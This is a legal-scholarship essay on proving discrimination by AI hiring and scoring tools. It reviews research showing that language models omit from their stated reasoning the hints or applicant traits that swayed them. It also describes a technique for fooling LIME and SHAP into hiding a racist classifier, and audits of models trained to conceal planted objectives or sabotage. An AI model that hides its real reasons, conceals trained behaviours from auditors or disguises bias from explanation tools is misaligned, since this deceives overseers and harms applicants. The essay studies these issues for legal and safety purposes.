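Even when the model behind a score no longer exists, the employer's records may contain an explanation that the model wrote. Suppose the warehouse company had used a language model, and the explanation in its log is that the applicant got 41 because she had never managed a night shift. That reason is lawful and may be true, but the explanation could omit her graduation year even if the year had also lowered her score.

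If the model still exists, an expert can check the explanation by testing what changes the score. An expert who has the model's weights can also look inside it for signs that it detected her age and try removing them.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Researchers call it faithful if it includes whatever influenced the answer. They usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

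Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes how this research developed. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that models followed biased cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, without mentioning them. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint's influence were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of an honest one. When further training made models rely on hints more, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

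Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, several released in late 2025 or early 2026. Depending on the model, models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed the answer. They acknowledged a professor's opinion 54% of the time and an appeal to consistency with an earlier answer 36% of the time. These rates also depend on how researchers classify the cases. In related work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

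Models trained to reason at length do seem better at this than other models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that these models named the cues significantly more often. But a court has to decide about one answer from one model, and even the most faithful of Young's 12 models left out the real influence about one time in ten.

Reasoning models write their reasoning in a separate passage before the answer, and an employer that stores only the answers would lose the passages most likely to help a plaintiff. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both the reasoning and the answer for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it. In 55.4% of the cases the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's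 GPT-OSS-120B contained them, though 93% of its reasoning passages did. Keyword searches are crude, since words like "source" or "consistent" can appear for other reasons.

### When the cause is race, sex or religion

The facts in a job application are quite different from hints in exam questions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Their program generated facts that might influence a decision, added or removed each one, and checked whether the decision changed and whether the model's reasoning cited the fact as a justification. They counted an influence as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

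In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women without mentioning it, and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names or affiliations. Most of these effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In two applications with identical finances, the reasoning treated the debt as decisive in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A human loan officer who judged the same debt in two ways would give a plaintiff a strong argument for pretext.

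Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, was much more open than the other models. For one race-related feature, it mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Its reasoning on one applicant included "Demographics: Shanice (likely underrepresented minority based on name)." In loan cases it noted demographic details and then called them irrelevant. Yet of 30 unmentioned influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found in the other six models, 17 had no significant effect on Grok.

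A model's reasoning can therefore mention a trait that did not affect the decision, or omit one that did. A jury that read the note about Shanice would probably think worse of Grok than of a model that never mentioned race, but a counterfactual test might show that race had more effect on the other model's decision. An employer worried about lawsuits would have a reason to prefer the model that never mentioned race, just as it might prefer a vendor that supplies scores without explanations.

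### False reasons with nobody lying

A model's unfaithful explanation resembles pretext, because in both cases the stated reason is not the real one. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, a false reason helps the plaintiff because people who hide their reasons usually have a motive to, and a jury can infer that the hidden reason was the forbidden one.

That inference is much weaker when a model wrote the explanation. Young hypothesizes that the gap between reasoning and answer is a by-product of training. If developers reward a model only for correct answers, it may learn to keep a hint in its reasoning, where it is useful, and leave it out of the answer, where it might look suspicious. On this account, nobody chose to conceal anything, and a recruiter who copies the false explanation into a rejection letter has not lied.

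The comparison with pretext is stronger if a person knew the model's explanations were unreliable. If the vendor had warned the warehouse company that the explanations omit age even when age affects the score, and the company kept sending them to applicants, it would be giving reasons it knew might be false. If someone had instructed the model not to mention age, that instruction would be good evidence of a motive. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide that it was doing so, and their method caught 85% of these biases.

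A plaintiff could fairly object that people often misreport their own reasons without lying, and that juries may still hold the falsehood against the employer. But a jury can watch a manager testify and decide whether the mistake was honest, which it cannot do with a model. A model's unfaithful explanation is better used to rebut the employer's lawful reason. Suppose an expert adds five years of night-shift management to the applicant's résumé and the score stays at 41. The explanation was then wrong about the score, and the company cannot rely on it to prove a same-decision defence. To show that the real reason was her age, the applicant would still need other evidence, such as a rerun with a later graduation year.

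### Dividing a score among its inputs

Scoring programs that don't write text can still come with explanations. The most popular tools for producing them are SHAP, introduced in the bank example involving Alice, and LIME. Both work from outside the program, by changing an applicant's details and recording the output.

Suppose the average applicant scores 60, which is 19 points above the warehouse applicant's 41. SHAP would divide those 19 points among her details, for example 11 for night shifts, 5 for the graduation year and 3 for everything else. It finds these shares by replacing various combinations of her details with values from other applicants. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of her application, runs them all through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the weights serving as the explanation.

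Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that a dishonest developer can exploit this method. The altered copies often look unlike any real application, so a second program can learn to recognise them. Using records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, Slack and colleagues built a program that labelled every Black defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. To hide this, they made the program use race only when the input looked like a real defendant, and a made-up feature unrelated to race when it looked like an altered copy.

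The disguise led LIME to rank the made-up feature, instead of race, as the most important one in every test case from Broward County, and led SHAP to do so in 84% of cases. The version built against LIME made the same decisions as the openly racist program every time, and the version built against SHAP did so 91% of the time. Later work such as *SHLIME* (2025) has tried to make the tools harder to fool.

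Like Michael Coscia's trading program, such a disguise would be strong evidence of intent, because hiding a bias is its only plausible use. The risk is that a court accepts a vendor's clean SHAP chart when no one has examined the code. An expert who changed only the race on a real defendant's record would probably expose the trick, because the altered record would still look real. But an expert who tested an impossible person, such as a 35-year-old who graduated in 1990, might trigger the harmless rule and find no bias.

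Attribution charts made in good faith can mislead too, as SHAP's did in Alice's case. Barach found them a poor guide to which decisions would change. A chart that attributes 5 points to the graduation year is a good reason to run a counterfactual test on the year, but it can't replace the test.

### What a model detects and what it uses

A neural network turns an application into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass from one layer of the network to the next. Interpretability researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the activations, such as whether the applicant is a woman. If the probe is usually right, the activations contain information about sex.

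A probe can show that a model holds information about a person's race or sex, but not that the information affected the output. Similarly, every partner who commented on Ann Hopkins knew she was a woman, and she still had to prove that her sex influenced the firm's decision. The judge in *Mobley* found it plausible that Workday's tools could detect the plaintiff's race and age, and a successful probe would prove that they could. An unsuccessful probe would prove less, because the model might store the information in a form that a simple classifier misses.

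Researchers test whether information in a model's activations affects its output by changing that information. In ablation, they remove it and run the network again. In steering, they strengthen it or push it towards a different value. If the output changes, the information was contributing to it. This applies the test in *Bostock*, which changes one thing at a time, to the inside of the model.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested how much researchers can learn by reading activations without changing them. They began by collecting odd behaviour from real conversations. When they asked Gemma 3, a Google model, to explain a piece of code, it misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's input names, "max" and "min", had misled it. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

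Karvonen and colleagues then gave an AI agent the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that describe activations in words or as lists of concepts. None of the tools improved the predictions. The descriptions usually included both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but one of the tools described the detail as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The agents had to guess at causes from what appeared together in the descriptions.

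A lawyer would have the same trouble with a report that the concept "older worker" was active when the model wrote 41. Karvonen and colleagues left out tools that change activations, because using them could have come close to running the experiment. They also pointed out that anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens. Training the models on the results of such experiments made them better at predicting their own behaviour, but training them to give open-ended explanations had mixed results.

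### Taking race out of a hiring model

Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran the experiment closest to a discrimination case, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They told models to act as a screening agent and decide whether to interview each candidate, using real résumés from information technology workers. Versions of a résumé differed only in whether they signalled a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt also included one of four warnings against bias, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement on fairness.

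With these simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small went from a 2-point gap in interview rates to an 11-point gap in favour of Black candidates. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed these gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

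Across the study the gaps reached 12 points, and they always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. A plaintiff relying on these results would therefore usually be white or male. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but when they removed it the gaps stayed about the same size.

Karvonen and Marks searched the chains of thought for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or sex as a reason. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning mode, in a setting where its interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. For 63 résumés, the decision changed when the candidate's race or sex did, but the reasoning did not acknowledge this in any of them.

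Next they changed the models' activations. This requires the weights, so they used four models with published weights, from Google and Mistral. At each layer they averaged the activations for texts about one group and for texts about the other. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction, *u*, along which the model distinguished the groups. If *v* is the list of activations at some point in the text and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along *u*, they replaced *v* with

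*v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

They moved every candidate to the same neutral position between the groups and left the rest of the activations unchanged. They did this for race and sex, at every layer and for every word. This usually reduced the gaps to below 1 point, and always to below 2.5.

Karvonen and Marks also tested the method with names removed, indicating race instead by membership of an alumni network from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or from Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates. The same change to the activations greatly reduced this preference, even though Karvonen and Marks had found the direction in an unrelated set of made-up texts.

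This result bears on the hardest part of testing an application like Derek Mobley's, deciding how to treat his college, Morehouse. Neutralising race inside the model leaves Morehouse in the application but removes much of what the model infers about race from it. If the score changes, Morehouse was at least partly a stand-in for race. Karvonen and Marks note that a college also signals prestige and region, but they regard the success of the race direction as their strongest evidence that race was responsible.

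Changing the activations also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points and moved average acceptance rates in unbiased settings by up to 1.8 points. A cruder version that erased the direction entirely left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. The study's prompts mostly lacked job descriptions. It also covered only race and sex, with two groups for each, so we can't assume that a direction for age would be as clean.

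### Networks trained to select groups equally

Models sometimes use a trait such as sex or race because developers trained them to treat groups more equally. One common method penalizes the model during training whenever it selects members of one group more often than another. The finished model doesn't receive sex or race as an input, so it may appear not to use them.

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, trained networks this way on photographs of celebrities to predict labels such as "smiling" or "attractive" at similar rates for men and women, or for other pairs of groups. They then trained probes to recover the group from the last layer. In 71 of 72 combinations of label and group, the probes tended to become more accurate as the penalty grew. In one combination, they identified sex with 98% accuracy, because the networks had learned to separate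 men from women to equalise the results.

A probe can't prove that a network uses what it has learned, so Lohaus and colleagues went further. They built another network that openly predicted each person's sex and added a correction for it:

corrected score = *f* + *a*₁*g* + *a*₂.

Here *f* is the ordinary score, *g* is the network's estimate of the person's sex, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are constants that set the size of the correction. With suitable constants, this network matched the penalised network's decisions about as closely as a retrained copy of the penalised network did. Lohaus and colleagues then replaced each person's *g* with the typical value for the other sex. Up to 30% of decisions changed, compared with about 7% when they retrained the network from a different random start.

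They concluded that such methods amount to disparate treatment and are likely to be unlawful in many situations in the United States. Their best legal argument is that the 1991 amendments to Title VII forbid employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests for different races or sexes, even for benign reasons. Adding points for one sex has the same effect as lowering its cutoff. Their argument is weaker because they swapped the sexes in their own network, not in the penalised one. Two networks can make nearly the same decisions for different reasons, so an ablation inside the penalised network would be better evidence.

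This case is also the reverse of the warehouse applicant's. The developers clearly had a purpose, since they added the penalty to change how the model treated the groups, but it is hard to identify a person the penalty harmed. Lohaus and colleagues acknowledged that, because retraining alone changes some decisions, they could not say that sex had made the difference for any one individual. A man rejected by such a network would have good evidence of a motive but might still fail to prove but-for causation.

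### Looking for hidden objectives

Interpretability researchers also audit whole models for goals their makers did not disclose. These audits are the closest anyone has come to looking for a motive inside a machine, where motive means an outcome the system acts to bring about, as in formal definitions of intention. To test an audit, researchers plant a goal in a model and check whether the audit finds it.

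In 2025 a group that included Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden goal, and three of four teams of human auditors found the goal. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same task to an AI agent. The agent succeeded 13% of the time, partly because it stuck to its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel raised the rate to 42%.

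*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder and broader test, with 56 models each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly preferring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained not to admit it. An AI investigator could question each model and make ten guesses. It found the behaviour 35.5% of the time by chatting alone, and 58% of the time with its best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that examined or changed the models' activations helped with some models but not with those that concealed their behaviour best. For those models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

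Steering a model towards honesty is a risky way to extract a confession, because the confession may be false. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models this way, the models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have. The investigator then followed false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

Auditors do better when nobody has tried to hide the goal, or when they know what to look for. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, found that a person working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and wrongly flagged neither of two harmless ones. The models had not been trained to conceal anything. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes planting three objectives in two models, including an objective to promote an invented brand of dessert. Suppressing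 the matching feature in the activations cut the planted behaviour from 100% to zero, which is good evidence that the feature caused it.

If a vendor had deliberately trained its hiring model to prefer younger people, an audit like these might find the preference, and investigators could then use the training records to identify who put it there. A preference that the model picked up from old hiring decisions may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely, and Karvonen and colleagues found that tools that had helped with planted behaviours did not help with natural ones.

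A clean audit is therefore weak evidence for a defendant. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden preference. If an audit would find such a preference 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If the audit would find it only 22% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%.

### What a court could do with the findings

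Ablation could answer the but-for question for one applicant. Suppose the warehouse model rejects her in 38 of 100 runs, but in only 15 of 100 after an expert neutralises age in the model's activations. Under the same formula and assumptions as for an edited résumé, the probability that age caused her rejection is at least 0.23/0.38, or about 61%. That would be enough under *Gross* if the expert removed only age.

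The employer's expert would dispute that. Neutralising age may have damaged the model's reading of the résumé, so some of the drop of 23 rejections might have nothing to do with age. A sensible control is to neutralise several directions unrelated to age and measure the change in the rejection rate. If it stays between 36 and 40, general damage is unlikely to explain a fall to 15. The employer could also argue that the direction labelled "age" carries information about experience or the date of her training. This is the *Hazen Paper* argument again, and her expert would have to show that the direction responds to age when experience is the same.

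Under Title VII's motivating-factor rule, a smaller effect would be enough, as it would with an edited résumé. A probe, a chart or a list of active concepts would not be enough under either rule.

On the view that only people have motives, the applicant would still have to connect these findings about the model to a person, for example by showing that the vendor's engineers ran the ablation before her rejection, saw the result and did not change the model.

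Different experts using the method also have to get the same answer. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested a technique for finding a circuit, the small part of a network responsible for a behaviour. Mahale applied it to one task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, using every combination of settings from published work, such as how to remove a component and how to measure the effect. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced an answer. When Mahale turned these answers into statements of the kind the EU's AI Act might require, 73% of pairs disagreed. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in the network's early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late ones.

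Fixing the most influential setting still left 59% of pairs in disagreement. This result comes from a single task on a small, old model, and finding circuits is more ambitious than removing one direction and counting rejections. Even so, a plaintiff's expert and a defendant's expert could each choose defensible settings and contradict each other in good faith. *Position* (2026), which reviews ten interpretability papers, argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. In a lawsuit, the expert should also choose the method before seeing which side it helps.

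It is unclear whether any American court has admitted a probe, an ablation or a SHAP chart as evidence of why a system made a decision. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, suggests asking whether an AI model is being used in a case for the purpose it was designed for. Researchers have mostly designed interpretability tools to find and fix faults in models, so a party using one to explain a single rejection should expect that question. A judge may also ask how the tool works. According to Thomson Reuters (2026), the notes to a proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence say that courts should ordinarily reject a process that nobody can explain. Several newer tools are themselves language models that describe another model's activations in words, and their descriptions raise the same doubts as a model's explanation of its own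 answer.

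## When a person decides on the machine's advice

Even if an expert could explain exactly why the software gave the warehouse applicant a score of 41, that would not explain why the company rejected her, because a recruiter saw the score and made the decision. This is the usual arrangement in hiring. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review.

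American courts use the cat's paw theory when the same problem arises between two people, one of them biased and the other making the decision. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire. The cat burns its paws, and the monkey takes the chestnuts.

### The hospital technician

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub, a technician at the hospital, served in the Army Reserve, which took him away one weekend a month and for two to three weeks of training a year. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, resented this and asked a colleague to help her "get rid of him". Her boss, Michael Korenchuk, called Staub's service a waste of taxpayers' money.

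In January 2004 Mulally gave Staub a written warning for leaving his work area and ordered him to report to her or Korenchuk whenever he had no patients. Staub said the rule he was accused of breaking did not exist. In April Korenchuk told Linda Buck, the vice president of human resources, that Staub had left his desk without informing a supervisor. Staub said he had left Korenchuk a voicemail. Buck read Staub's personnel file and fired him. Staub complained that Mulally had made up the original accusation out of hostility to his military service, but Buck never asked Mulally about it.

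Nobody suggested that Buck herself minded Staub's military service. Staub sued under a 1994 statute that protects members of the armed forces and uses a motivating-factor test like Title VII's. A jury awarded him $57,640. The appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had not relied blindly on the two supervisors but had also read Staub's file and spoken to one of his co-workers.

The Supreme Court ruled for Staub but rejected his broadest argument, that the hospital was liable if a biased report led to his dismissal. If the person who fires someone does not know that bias prompted a report, the justices reasoned, bias might be a causal factor in the dismissal, but it would be "a considerable stretch" to call it a motivating one. They also rejected the hospital's argument that Buck had to be biased, because an employer could then protect itself by giving the power to fire to an isolated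 personnel officer and asking that officer to read the file first.

The Court's rule requires that a supervisor act out of bias, that the supervisor intend the act to cause an adverse decision, and that the act be a proximate cause of that decision, meaning that the connection is not too remote or accidental. Buck's use of her own judgment did not break the connection, because an injury can have more than one proximate cause.

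A separate investigation doesn't automatically break the causal link either. The employer isn't liable if the investigation leads to dismissal for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased act, but under this statute the employer has to prove that. The biased report can still be a cause if the investigator considers it without establishing that the dismissal was entirely justified on other grounds.

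Justice Alito agreed with the result but thought a motive had to be in the mind of whoever made the decision. In his view, an officer who rubber-stamps a recommendation, or who learns that information may be biased and does not look into it, has handed the decision to the person who supplied the recommendation or information. But an officer who investigates reasonably and finds nothing wrong would protect the employer, much as a judge who believes a witness does not hand the decision to the witness. The majority answered that a supervisor, unlike a witness, exercises power the employer has delegated.

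### A model in the supervisor's place

If the warehouse company's software plays Mulally's role and the recruiter plays Buck's, proximate cause is the easiest requirement to meet, because the score reached the recruiter shortly before the rejection and the recruiter's judgment does not break the causal connection. The applicant would still have to show that the score influenced the recruiter.

The Court also relied on Mulally and Korenchuk being the hospital's agents. Judge Lin held in *Mobley* that a vendor can be an agent of the employers that use its screening tools. Chang argues that this holding does not depend on the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidance on AI in hiring, which the agency withdrew in January 2025. Congress did not define "agent" in Title VII, so courts should give the word its ordinary common-law meaning. But the agent under this theory is the vendor, a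 company with employees, and a court would still need to find a motive somewhere within it.

The comparison fails on intention. Mulally gave the warning because of Staub's service and wanted him gone, whereas a scoring program returns a number without wanting the recruiter to do anything. The applicant can't establish intent by showing that rejection was a predictable result of a low score, because the Court said, much as it had in *Feeney*, that even a foreseeable consequence is not enough to show intent.

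A footnote in *Staub* makes the requirement a little easier to meet. Under traditional tort law, a person also intends a result if they believe it is substantially certain to follow. An engineer who knows that customers automatically reject everyone below 50 therefore intends the rejection of anyone whose score the engineer lowers below 50. If a recruiter reviews each score, rejection is less certain. Either way, the footnote doesn't remove the requirement that the engineer lowered the score because of age.

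The biased supervisor could also be a manager whose past decisions the software learned from. A manager who turned away older applicants in 2015 out of prejudice intended those rejections, but not the rejection of a woman who applied in 2026. A court would probably also find the earlier decisions too remote a cause of her rejection.

### Who could supply the missing motive

The theory works best when an employee of the company configured the software. For example, the personnel director switched on the graduation-year factor after a complaint that the staff were getting old. The director was acting within the scope of the job, wanted fewer older people hired and expected low scores to produce rejections. The recruiter is then in Buck's position, and the company cannot rely on the recruiter's innocence.

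The applicant is suing over age, so she also has to satisfy the but-for standard. Fordham Law describes a 2012 case, *Daniels v. Pioneer Central School District*, in which a federal trial court in New York held that this stricter standard does not rule out the cat's paw theory. But she has to show that the director's setting changed the result, whereas Staub needed to show only that hostility to his service was a motivating factor.

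A vendor's employee could play the same role, as in Judge Lin's hypothetical about a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges. So could anyone whose opinions contribute to the score. If Mulally's warning had gone into an automated conduct score, and Buck had fired Staub because the score was low, Staub's case would be much the same, as long as Mulally expected the warning to count against him.

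Customers are harder to fit into this analysis. Cunningham-Parmeter (2023), in *Discrimination by Algorithm*, discusses companies that let customers rate workers, such as Uber, which removes drivers whose average falls below about 4.6 stars out of five. Suppose a food delivery customer gives every female driver one star. Cunningham-Parmeter argues that if the company's program automatically dismisses drivers below a certain average, the company has given its customers the power to fire and should be strictly liable for dismissals caused by their bias. If a manager decides, the company should be liable only if the biased ratings motivated the decision.

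This distinction is useful for software generally because it depends on how much power the employer delegates. But it is hard to reconcile with *Staub*. The customer may want to insult the driver without wanting her to lose her job. The Court also did not decide whether an employer is liable for a biased co-worker, let alone a customer.

If the recruiter knew that the software marks people down for being older and followed the score anyway, the applicant might not need the cat's paw theory, because the recruiter would have knowingly applied an age criterion. If the recruiter had only heard rumours that the software was biased, Justice Alito would treat a failure to investigate as delegation. Delegation helps an applicant when the information came from a hostile supervisor, but not when it came from a program, because a program has no motive.

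Some scholars would therefore accept a lesser kind of fault. Cunningham-Parmeter cites Stephanie Bornstein, who regards recklessness as a bridge between negligence and the intent that Title VII requires, and Dallan Flake, who would ask what the employer knew about biased feedback and how it responded. One federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, went part of the way in *Vasquez v. Empress Ambulance Service* (2016). It held that an employer could be liable if its own negligence allowed a low-level co-worker's retaliation to get a woman fired. Negligence there allowed the co-worker's forbidden motive to be attributed to the employer despite the co-worker's low rank. No court has clearly held that negligence is enough when no person had a forbidden motive.

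### The innocent decision-maker in Britain

British law makes causation easier to prove than most American statutes do, but it is stricter about whose motive counts. The causation test comes from *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), in which a man was turned down for a job after making complaints under race discrimination law. XpertHR's *Conscious motivation is not a prerequisite for victimisation* explains that the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, thought it was enough that the complaints significantly influenced the outcome, even if the interviewers did not realise it. The complaints need not be the main reason, and the result might have been the same without them.

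Thompsons' *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* notes that the dispute partly concerned the mark one interviewer gave Nagarajan for articulacy. So British judges have already dealt with a biased score given by someone who may not have known it was biased. But the scorer was a person who also helped make the decision.

In *CLFIS v Reynolds* (2015), different people supplied the information and made the decision. Dr Mary Reynolds was chief medical officer of the insurer Canada Life under a consultancy agreement. According to Freeths' *Employment Review* (2015), a managing director gave a presentation, prepared with another manager's help, on perceived problems with her performance, and the company's UK general manager then ended the agreement. Reynolds, who was 73, claimed age discrimination.

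The Court of Appeal rejected the composite approach, which combines one person's motive with another person's act. In the passage reproduced in *CLFIS v Dr Mary Reynolds judgment 'Focus on the discriminator'* (2015), Lord Justice Underhill required the individual who did the act to have personally acted for the forbidden reason. His main concern was fairness to a manager who had no bad motive. Under the British rules, if the employer were liable for the manager's act, the manager would be personally liable too.

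A claimant in this position has to sue over the biased report as a separate act. In a later case, *Ferridge-Gunn*, the tribunal let the claimant add a claim against the colleague who had allegedly supplied the biased information, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dismissal is discriminatory only if decision-maker personally had discriminatory motive*.

Whistleblowers have a partial exception. In *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Jhuti* (2019), a UK Supreme Court case, Ms Jhuti had reported wrongdoing during her trial period, and her line manager bullied her in response and created a false record of poor performance. The company asked another employee to decide whether to dismiss her. Jhuti was on sick leave and could not give her side, so the decision-maker believed the record and dismissed her. The court held unanimously that when a superior wants someone dismissed for one reason and hides it behind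 an invented one, the hidden reason is the reason for the dismissal.

The *Jhuti* exception is narrow. In *Henderson v GCRM Ltd & Ors* (2025), an embryologist in Glasgow was dismissed after raising concerns about staffing. The manager who dismissed her had joined the group only weeks earlier, had never visited the laboratory and relied heavily on material from the embryologist's line manager and an investigator. The original tribunal found that their hostility to her disclosures had "filtered through" into the decision. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such influence was not enough, because *Jhuti* applies only if someone deliberately manipulated the evidence or invented a reason. It sent the case back for the tribunal to decide whether anyone had.

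A recruiter who relies in good faith on a language model's false explanation resembles the manager in *Jhuti*. Under *Henderson*, however, the *Jhuti* exception would not apply unless a person had, for example, instructed the model to leave age out of its explanation.

*Reynolds* is also an obstacle for scholars such as Kelly-Lyth, who would treat a biased score as direct discrimination whatever anyone was thinking. Underhill wrote that an employer is liable only through an individual employee or agent whose own act was discriminatory, and software is neither an employee nor an agent. The best answer to this objection is that he was choosing between two people and protecting the innocent one. If a claimant treated the deduction of points for age as the employer's own act, separate from the rejection, the recruiter would face no personal liability and the reason for the rule would not apply.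 The concern about personal liability also has less force in the United States, where federal appeals courts have generally held that Title VII does not make individual supervisors personally liable.

### How far people follow biased advice

Every version of the theory requires proof that the advice influenced the decision. Employers often respond that a person reviewed each case. Wilson and colleagues tested how well such review protects applicants in an experiment with 528 people recruited online in the United States.

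Each participant read short descriptions of four jobs, one at a time, and had four minutes to choose three of five male applicants for interview. Four of the applicants were qualified, with work histories that other volunteers had rated about equal. Two of these four were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth applicant had the wrong experience, and the researchers discarded any choice that included him, so every remaining choice favoured one group by two to one.

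Participants saw no advice for the first job. For the other three, they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had set in advance. Some were balanced, some always favoured one group, and some favoured a group about as often as real résumé-ranking models had in a simulation. After exclusions, 1,526 choices remained.

| Advice shown for high-status jobs | Estimated chance that a participant chose more white applicants |
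|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Favoured white applicants 74% of the time | 75% |
| Always favoured white applicants | 90% |
| Always favoured the other group | 9% |

Without advice, participants showed no significant preference for white or non-white applicants, so the advice did not simply reinforce a bias they already had. They also followed it when it contradicted common racial stereotypes. Neither hiring experience nor existing beliefs about race and status made a detectable difference. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor shifted towards them. When the advice always favoured non-white applicants for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to prefer white applicants than with no advice.

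Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing applicants seemed to help a little. It raised selection of applicants who did not fit the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The study is good evidence that human review alone does not remove bias, but it probably overstates what happens in an ordinary personnel office. The participants were paid $8.65 for about 25 minutes and had nothing at stake. The applicants were equally good by design, so a recommendation was a reasonable way to break a tie. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people over-relied on AI less often when a task was easy, and note that experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people amplify or reduce an AI system's bias.

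Causation is also hard to prove for any one person on these figures. When the advice always favoured white applicants, 90.4% of choices left out one of the two non-white applicants, so each of them had a 45.2% risk of rejection. With no advice the risk was 24.7%. By the formula used for a model's varying answers, the probability that the advice caused a particular rejection is at least 20.5/45.2, or about 45%, and it equals that fraction if biased advice never helps the people it disfavours. Someone suing under a but-for standard would fall just short on these numbers, even though nearly everyone followed the advice, because many of those rejected would have lost a close contest anyway.

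### Records of a real review

An employer that says its recruiter reached an independent decision should be able to show how. *Staub* sets no minimum review time per file or rate of disagreement with the recommendation. The test is whether the decision was justified apart from the biased input, and several kinds of records are relevant.

Override rates are the most obvious evidence of how much a person relied on the machine's advice. In the humanities grants case, the judge found no example of staff overriding a yes from ChatGPT. A rate for all decisions can mislead, however, because a recruiter may often reject people the software recommended but almost never interview people it marked down. The applicant therefore needs the rate for people with low scores. She should also ask whether the recruiter interviewed low-scoring younger applicants more often than low-scoring older ones, which would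 suggest that the recruiter was biased.

Time per file is a weaker measure. Three seconds is too short to read a résumé, but ten minutes may only mean that the recruiter left the page open. Wilson and colleagues allowed roughly a minute for each qualified résumé to match the time pressure of real screening, and people who spent that minute were still heavily influenced by the machine's advice.

What the recruiter was able to read matters more. Buck read Staub's personnel file, but the file contained Mulally's warning, so even a careful reading could not remove the influence of Mulally's bias. A recruiter who reads only a summary written by the model has the same problem. The managers in the Meta layoffs would have it too if, as the workers allege, taking leave lowered the ratings the managers consulted. A log showing that the recruiter opened the original résumé before seeing the score is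 much better evidence of independence.

Written reasons help if the recruiter wrote them at the time and they refer to facts in the application. "Low score" is not an independent reason, and neither is a phrase copied from the model's explanation. The recruiter should also have applied the same reason to other applicants. If the recruiter rejected the warehouse applicant for lacking night-shift experience but interviewed three high scorers who also lacked it, then lacking that experience was not enough by itself to get her rejected.

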